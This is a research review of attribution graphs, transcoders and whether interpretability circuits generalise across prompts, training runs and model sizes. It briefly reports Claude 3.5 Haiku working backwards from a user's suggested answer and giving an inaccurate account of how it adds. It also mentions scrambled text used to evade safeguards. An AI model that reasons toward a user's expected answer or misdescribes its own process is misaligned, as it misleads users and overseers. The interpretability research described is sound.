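In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how learned features combine when a large language model produces a particular word. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

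### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make circuits hard to trace because a learned feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time, so it can stand in for the layer. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes a layer's activations.

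Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here aₗ lists the strengths of the features at layer l, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. E and D are matrices of learned weights, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimizes the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

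Features that write to many layers make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the shorter graph omits this interaction. If the original model has the same interaction, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

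Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by covering only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. A replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor guide to how the original works, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study.

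### Building the graph for one prompt

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each attention head attends and the scaling factors used in layer normalisation, and hold these fixed.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction, and add an error term equal to whatever the prediction missed. The replacement now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt.
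3. Calculate how strongly each active feature, input token and error term influenced each later feature and the output.
4. Prune the parts and connections that had little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
6. Change the activations of these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing attention and normalisation in the first step makes the third step simple. The only nonlinear operation left is each feature's threshold, so the influence of feature s on feature t is

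influence = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much each unit of it adds to the input of t. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 3. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.8 and an error term 0.4, the total input is 4.2. "Texas" supplied 71% of it, and about 10% has no explanation.

A short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, the researchers turn the influences on each part into shares that add up to 1 and put them in a table A. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence through paths of two steps, and so on, so the influence through paths of every length is

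A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the parts while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the grouping of features with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one group. In the graph, each of the last three words activates features for its initial, which then support the "say DAG" node. When the researchers reversed the sign of the activations for one word, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

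These checks are not fully independent of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues keep attention fixed during the intervention and choose the range of layers where it has the largest effect. They also hold the other activations in that range fixed, so direct effects on features there are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's output.

### Planning a rhyme

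Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that Haiku, which writes one token at a time, produced most of the line without planning the rhyme and chose a rhyming word only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, the sound of "grab it" activated features for rhyming syllables, which activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then supported "say rabbit" at the end of the line. The model had therefore represented candidate endings before it wrote the line's first word.

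The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

Another graph traced the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit", so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it as well as the last word.

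Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. For example, Haiku's own second line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, because the interventions changed whole lines and worked only at the position the graph identified. But the 70% figure measures how often researchers can impose an ending, not how often the model plans one. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku sometimes doesn't plan the rhyme.

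### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum and the other works out its last digit.

| | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What it concludes | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together these give 95. The features in the middle of the last-digit path work like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

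Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. Before the threshold, a feature's input from the two numbers is a sum of one contribution from each. Write f(x, y) for that input. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If it adds a contribution from each number and compares the total with a threshold, both totals must be above the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be above it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to that pair. A single step of this kind therefore can't detect the sum exactly. The network first has to recognise particular combinations and then combine those that give the same answer.

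The researchers labelled these features with unusual precision by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This exposed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. Nobody can list every possible refusal or harmful request, so similar mistakes in labelling features for those would be harder to catch.

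Interventions mostly supported the two paths and confirmed that they are partly separate, but the exact digits did not always match the graph. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98. The approximate path kept the sum in the nineties, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so the final digits being added are 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. This is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than the original sum, because the same feature does the same addition in very different text.

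When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described a different method. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers made a graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating human explanations, but learned to add through training on the answers. Haiku's description is correct arithmetic, but it leaves out the approximate path, which the interventions show affects the answer. Error terms could still hide some carrying.

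The two paths may not be the only good description of the computation either. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers partly as angles, much like the small network that adds modulo 113. Ameisen and colleagues think their features largely show approximate and exact versions of that method, but acknowledge that features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

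### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even for those they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one reason. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. These errors affect later features, so they can account for a larger share of a graph. In one example from the 18-layer model, the researchers traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens. The other 39% started in error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. A more lenient measure, which counts only the immediate inputs to important parts, gave 80%.

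Error terms can make up far more of the graph when the text is unusual. Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, but nearly every part of the graph at those letters was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This matters for safety because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

Because the newer method holds attention fixed, its graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The older method of analyzing induction heads would explain that. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows it copying the letter B, but not how it found that B was correct.

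The graphs also include only active features, although suppressing a feature can cause the model to answer. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for well-known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph for Jordan alone would have omitted the suppressed features.

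Even a graph with small error terms might describe a different mechanism from the original model's. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so graphs are more reliable about short steps than about long chains.

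Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can sometimes find the main mechanisms within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, plus time for experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would probably miss important computations. An audit that found no problems would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

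### One prompt and one token

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one token on one prompt. Its connection strengths depend on the attention patterns in that run, and its error terms are also specific to that run. A small change to the prompt can alter both, so even a correct graph may not describe what the model does on other prompts.

Comparing graphs from different prompts can miss shared mechanisms. Haiku used similar groups of features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features may do the same job, so a lack of overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms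 differ.

A general account would need connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate a fixed weight V between two features from the transcoder, but many large weights join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To filter these out, they multiply V by

average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ)

where the averages are over many texts. The remaining connections are easier to interpret, but the filter also hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, they never occur together and their connection gets a score of zero. Fixed weights also leave out connections that run through attention. The method worked best on addition, where the researchers could restrict it to features that matter for sums.

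Long reasoning is also hard to trace because each graph treats all the earlier text as given, including text the model wrote. If a model makes a bad assumption at token 300 and acts on it at token 4,000, the graph for the action may show that the assumption mattered but not why the model made it. At one to two hours per graph, covering all 5,000 tokens of a piece of reasoning would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours, and someone would still have to connect the graphs. An agent's behaviour also depends on search results, files and other material that its actions brought into the prompt.

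A graph for a well-chosen token can still reveal something about a model's reasoning. In one test, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at those instead, which supports this explanation. But the researchers had a clear idea of what to look for, and the graph didn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

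### Tools, attention and newer models

Anthropic later released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in its fellowship programme. It builds graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users test the graphs by changing features. People can also explore graphs on the website Neuronpedia, where Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. Arora and colleagues avoid this training by tracing neurons instead.

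Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the largest gap in the original method. If researchers write the current position and an earlier one as sums of features, an attention head's match score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · Wvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at an earlier position, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Researchers can then list the feature pairs that contributed most. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

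This filled in the missing part of the "Aunt Sally" example. The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because of self-repair.

On the multiple-choice question, the researchers found attention heads that attend to "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's choice. They couldn't fully explain how Haiku identified the correct answer, because error terms hid some of the inputs.

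When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and another does so if it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Unexpectedly, the researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the right colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

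The new method uses sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, so influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. Where a head attends also depends on the scores of competing positions, which researchers still have to inspect by hand. Barez and colleagues describe a different approach, in which researchers retrain a model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. The retrained model's performance stays close to the original's, and its attribution graphs have fewer intermediate parts.

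AI agents could reduce the human labour, though some steps are easier to automate than others. In the original work, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Goodfire's agents have since automated part of the labelling by writing and testing descriptions of individual neurons. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 project in which agents audit models for alignment problems, partly with interpretability tools. An agent can find a problem without explaining the circuit behind it, so success in an audit doesn't show that agents can read attribution graphs. Agents' explanations would need the same experimental checks as human ones, especially since Haiku gave a plausible but wrong account of how it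 adds.

Both of the main 2025 studies concern models that are now old, and Anthropic's 2026 posts on interpretability give more space to other methods. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) identifies representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shows that they affect its outputs. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Work on circuits has also continued. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. If that preliminary result holds up, researchers could use these connections to choose which features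 to test, even when they can't interpret the whole graph.

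## Whether a circuit holds for other inputs and larger models

Most published circuits come from one kind of prompt in one model, but people usually want to apply the findings more widely. A company that monitors a chatbot needs an explanation that holds for whatever users type, and a developer may want to reuse a finding on a model that doesn't exist yet. An explanation gives only shallow understanding if it fits the cases researchers used to find it but doesn't predict what happens beyond them, and testing it on those original cases may not reveal the problem.

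An explanation can transfer in four ways:

- to other prompts for the same task
- to other training runs, which may start from different random weights or use different settings
- to other architectures
- to larger models

A circuit explanation that holds for new inputs may not hold when the model's training, architecture or size changes, and one that survives any one of these changes may not survive the others. A company's next model often differs from its last in training, architecture and size at once, so when an explanation fails there, it can be hard to tell why.

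### Induction heads

Induction heads have the best evidence of transfer to other inputs and larger models. After "A B … A", they make "B" more likely to come next, in the same two stages as in the indirect-object circuit. First, a previous-token head stores, at the position of "B", the information that the preceding token was "A". Then, at the second "A", the induction head uses this information to attend to "B" and copy it, which raises its logit.

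The induction circuit works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's logit. Models with one layer did not develop induction heads, but every model with two or more layers did, including the largest, which had 40 layers and about 13 billion weights.

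The heads appeared abruptly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

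Two experiments suggest that the induction heads cause the improvement. In the first, the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, so that a single layer was enough for induction. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In the second, the researchers removed the induction heads from small models. In the models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

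### What recurrence does not show

Finding induction heads in a large model doesn't show how much of its in-context learning they account for. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described that evidence as correlational. They suggested that the sudden improvement in in-context learning during training might mark the point at which a model learns to chain heads across layers in general. Larger models have more heads and therefore more possible chains, so other mechanisms could account for most of their in-context learning. The researchers also had only one training run of each model and about 15 snapshots of each large one.

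Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model did more than copy. One that passed the repetition test also attended to the matching word in a translated sentence. Another found earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on the right ones. This makes a larger role for such heads plausible, but we can't tell from a few examples how much of the model's ability depends on them.

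Later ablations tested somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing every induction head found in three models and testing them on artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance, so either the search had missed some induction heads or something else was contributing to its performance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

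Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "A" and the induction head attends to the token after it. Both mechanisms pass the repetition test, so passing it doesn't show which one a model uses.

### Other prompts for the same task

The circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small provides a clear test of whether a circuit holds for other prompts. Its three-step procedure removes any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. Inserting the sentence "Mary was happy" just before the clause about John and the drink makes both names occur twice, so the procedure should fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried 200 such prompts, and 200 more in which "Mary" occurred three times, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic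 Interpretability* (2024).

The table gives the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The researchers found the revised circuits afterwards for the new prompts.

| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still preferred "Mary" by odds of about 8 to 1 when both names were repeated. The original circuit did better than the model on both kinds of new prompt, although the procedure it was thought to follow should have failed on them.

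Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they tested the circuit. They ablated every connection outside it. Because "Mary" never repeats in the original prompts, these included the connections that would have carried information about a repeated "Mary". The circuit could therefore detect only the repeated "John", and it suppressed that name every time. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names. The circuit's high score came from the ablation and did not reflect how the model solves the task.

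The researchers searched again and found that the model used the same 26 heads for the new prompts. The original circuit had 110 connections, and they had to add 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. They also found an early head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model did better when that name was "Mary". They did not fully work out how the model selects which repeated name to suppress.

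Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This holds for the list of heads, but the three-step procedure, which most people would remember as the explanation, gave the wrong prediction after one short sentence was added.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Conversely, changing the prompts can make a single mechanism look like several. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task that requires a model to copy a token from an earlier sequence. They built a separate set of prompts for each of four token frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed set. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

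Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer connections than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, but it isn't enough on its own to conclude that a model has special machinery for rare words.

To test whether the connections found for only one set of prompts were specialised, the researchers added them to the connections common to all five sets and measured accuracy on every set. Specialised connections should have helped mainly on the prompts they came from. In the largest model, the added ones raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on those prompts and by 73 points on the others, so the apparent specialisation was mostly a product of the search.

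This test can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Connections specific to one of these rules did not help with the other.

A circuit found on one set of prompts can still be incomplete. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-token circuits being larger and including most of what the others contained. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, so it may be specific to copying.

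They varied only how common the tokens were, and changes in wording may matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and others, which traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. The circuits fell into families that depended on the sentence template. A name mover could carry quite different internal signals in different templates and still perform its usual function.

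### Circuits with a guarantee

If a circuit depends on which examples the researcher happened to choose, one remedy is to keep only the parts that survive a change of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by deleting each example at random with probability p and running an ordinary search on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep the parts that the search selects in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. The parts they keep then stay in the circuit after any r changes to the set of examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

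r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments usually use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These values give a limit of 1.17 changes, so the guarantee covers only one. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would extend it to 59 changes but leave each search with very little data.

The guarantee covers which parts the search selects, not what the model does on a new prompt, so Anani and colleagues measured that separately. In GPT-2 small, the main benefit was smaller circuits. On a task that requires a number greater than a given one, the certified circuit used 0.8% of the model's connections and the ordinary one used 4%, and both were always right on new prompts. On a harder version of the indirect-object task, the certified circuit was only slightly smaller, but its accuracy on new prompts was 91%, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

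The gains for images look much larger but are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, ordinary circuits in one classifier were right 60% of the time and certified circuits 94%, while the whole model was right 7% of the time. Anani and colleagues made a separate circuit for each kind of object and tested it only on pictures of that object, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails also can't explain the model's failures. The method makes the list of parts more stable, but these accuracy figures are weak evidence that the list describes what the model does.

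### Other training runs

Two networks can learn different algorithms for the same task even when both get every answer right. The network that adds numbers modulo 113, described earlier, represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method.

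They call the method of adding angles the clock algorithm. In the alternative, the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the sum from the direction of the midpoint. For a single circle, the score for a possible answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

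pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, and it shows where the pizza algorithm is weak. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8. From this circle alone, the network can't tell that the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

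The two formulas make different predictions, so Zhong and colleagues could test which one a network followed. In a network whose attention they held constant, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, this network got 33% of sums right, and it failed on pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, it got 91% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

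They then trained many more networks, varying their width and how freely attention could respond to the input. Networks with freer attention were more likely to learn the clock algorithm, but wider networks needed freer attention to learn it instead of the pizza algorithm. Some networks seemed to combine the two. The random starting weights also affected which algorithm a network learned.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer met the researchers' strict test for circular representations, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained. A thorough and correct explanation of one clock network would have been a poor guide to the rest.

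*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several pieces of partial information about it. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together pick out one. When the inputs are suitably reordered, neurons from a pizza network look almost identical to simpler neurons.

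Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. The abstract account applies to more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know whether it uses the midpoint.

### Further training of the same model

Further training can also change a model's mechanisms. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared each of two 7-billion-weight models that write from left to right with a version retrained to fill in missing words in any order. They used only examples that both versions got right, and took the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores in each version.

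On the indirect-object task, the overlap was 0.19 for one pair of models and 0.09 for the other. On Countdown, which requires combining numbers to reach a target, it was 0.01 and 0.03. Low overlap alone proves little, as the copying experiments showed. But on Countdown, the average layer of the influential parts, weighted by score, also shifted much earlier, from about 17 to about 5 in both pairs. On the indirect-object task, it shifted slightly later.

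Kong and colleagues don't claim that these connections make up complete circuits, and they can't separate the effects of the new training objective from those of the new data. Still, the retrained models started from the original weights, which should make them more likely to keep the same connections. An explanation found before further training needs another test afterwards, particularly if the training changes how the model produces its answers.

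### Larger models

The first serious test of circuit methods on a large model was partly successful. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer text. Existing methods, including activation patching, worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that mattered.

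The methods transferred to a large model, but explaining what the heads do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that the queries and keys of the heads that pick the letter partly represent a position in a list, such as "the second item". This explanation worked well with the usual labels A, B, C and D. But the second item is then always B, so ordinary questions can't distinguish a head that tracks positions from one that tracks letters. When the researchers used random labels, their explanation proved only partial.

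A 2024 study by Tigges and others found more encouraging results in smaller models. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, it followed several circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. These models all belong to one family and had similar training, so the result is weak evidence about other architectures.

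### Architecture and size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh notes that most leading models already use grouped-query attention or something similar.

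The table gives the number of attention heads Venkatesh had to ablate in each model, one after another, before performance on a task fell by 80%. The task used only facts that every model in the family could output correctly.

| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated patterns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | – | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
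| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model could not do the repeated-pattern task.)

The difference between families is much larger than any consistent effect of size, which counts against the assumption that bigger models must have more scattered circuits. Grouped-query attention is only one possible explanation for this difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and methods. The two families also received the factual questions in different formats. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

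Part of the difference may also come from how heads are counted. In Qwen2.5 7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts all seven.

A small number of essential heads doesn't necessarily mean a small circuit either. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer. All later layers depend on that layer, so damage there might prevent the model from processing the prompt properly. Venkatesh showed that ablating heads in other layers did not cause this harm, so the model doesn't break whenever a head is ablated. A better check would be to test whether the same first-layer head is just as essential for unrelated tasks.

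The results also depend on the prompts. When Venkatesh tested the largest Pythia model on all the facts it knew, not just the easier ones that the whole family knew, the number of heads fell from 93 to 4. The Qwen2.5 results barely changed. If that stability holds up, it would help people monitor models through circuits. But the location of the most important head for indirect objects still varied with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. It was in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the other two.

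### Many narrow rules that look like one algorithm

A shallow explanation can also come from testing too few inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules. For example, a neuron might respond only when a number in the problem or the answer falls in a certain range or fits a certain pattern, and then raise the logits of suitable answers. No rule can add numbers by itself, but enough of them together usually favour the right answer.

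A collection of rules can look like a general procedure on a small set of prompts. If a model's rules give the right answer for 97% of two-digit sums, a researcher who tries 20 random sums has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. Patching a whole MLP layer may not reveal the difference either. If copying the layer's activation from "36 + 59" into a run on "21 + 14" changes the answer to 95, the result is consistent with both a general procedure and a collection of rules. The researcher might conclude that the layer "does addition" and expect it to handle four-digit numbers, for which the model may have few rules.

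Removing single neurons can distinguish between the two explanations. Removing a neuron should affect sums of all kinds if it is part of a general procedure, but mostly the sums that fit its rule if it applies a narrow one. This test requires a wide range of inputs, such as the 10,000 sums on which Anthropic recorded the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Narrow rules can still be useful in many contexts, as Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature was. An explanation made of such rules can be deep if it specifies when each one applies, but it becomes shallow when someone summarises the rules as "the model adds" and relies on that summary for untested sums.

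### Testing an explanation before relying on it

Across these studies, the parts identified in models have carried over to other inputs and models better than the explanations of what those parts do. Induction heads recur in almost every transformer that researchers have checked, and GPT-2 small reuses the same 26 heads when the prompts change. But the three-step procedure and the list-position account of Chinchilla were both incomplete. The original prompts could not show this because they tied together two properties that can vary separately. In the prompts behind the three-step procedure, the wrong answer was also the repeated one, and in those used with Chinchilla, the second answer was also the one labelled B.

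Before relying on an explanation, researchers can test whether it holds beyond the original prompts. They can list what those prompts have in common, write new prompts that break each regularity, and record what the explanation predicts before running the model. In the indirect-object prompts, only the wrong name repeats. The three-step explanation predicts no preference when both names repeat, but the model prefers one name at odds of 8 to 1, which refutes the explanation. This test requires no new interpretability method.

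Researchers should compare a circuit with the whole model on each prompt, including prompts the model gets wrong. If Nainani and colleagues had measured only whether the circuit gave the right name, it would have seemed to pass on all three kinds of prompt. But its confidence stayed high while the whole model's fell.

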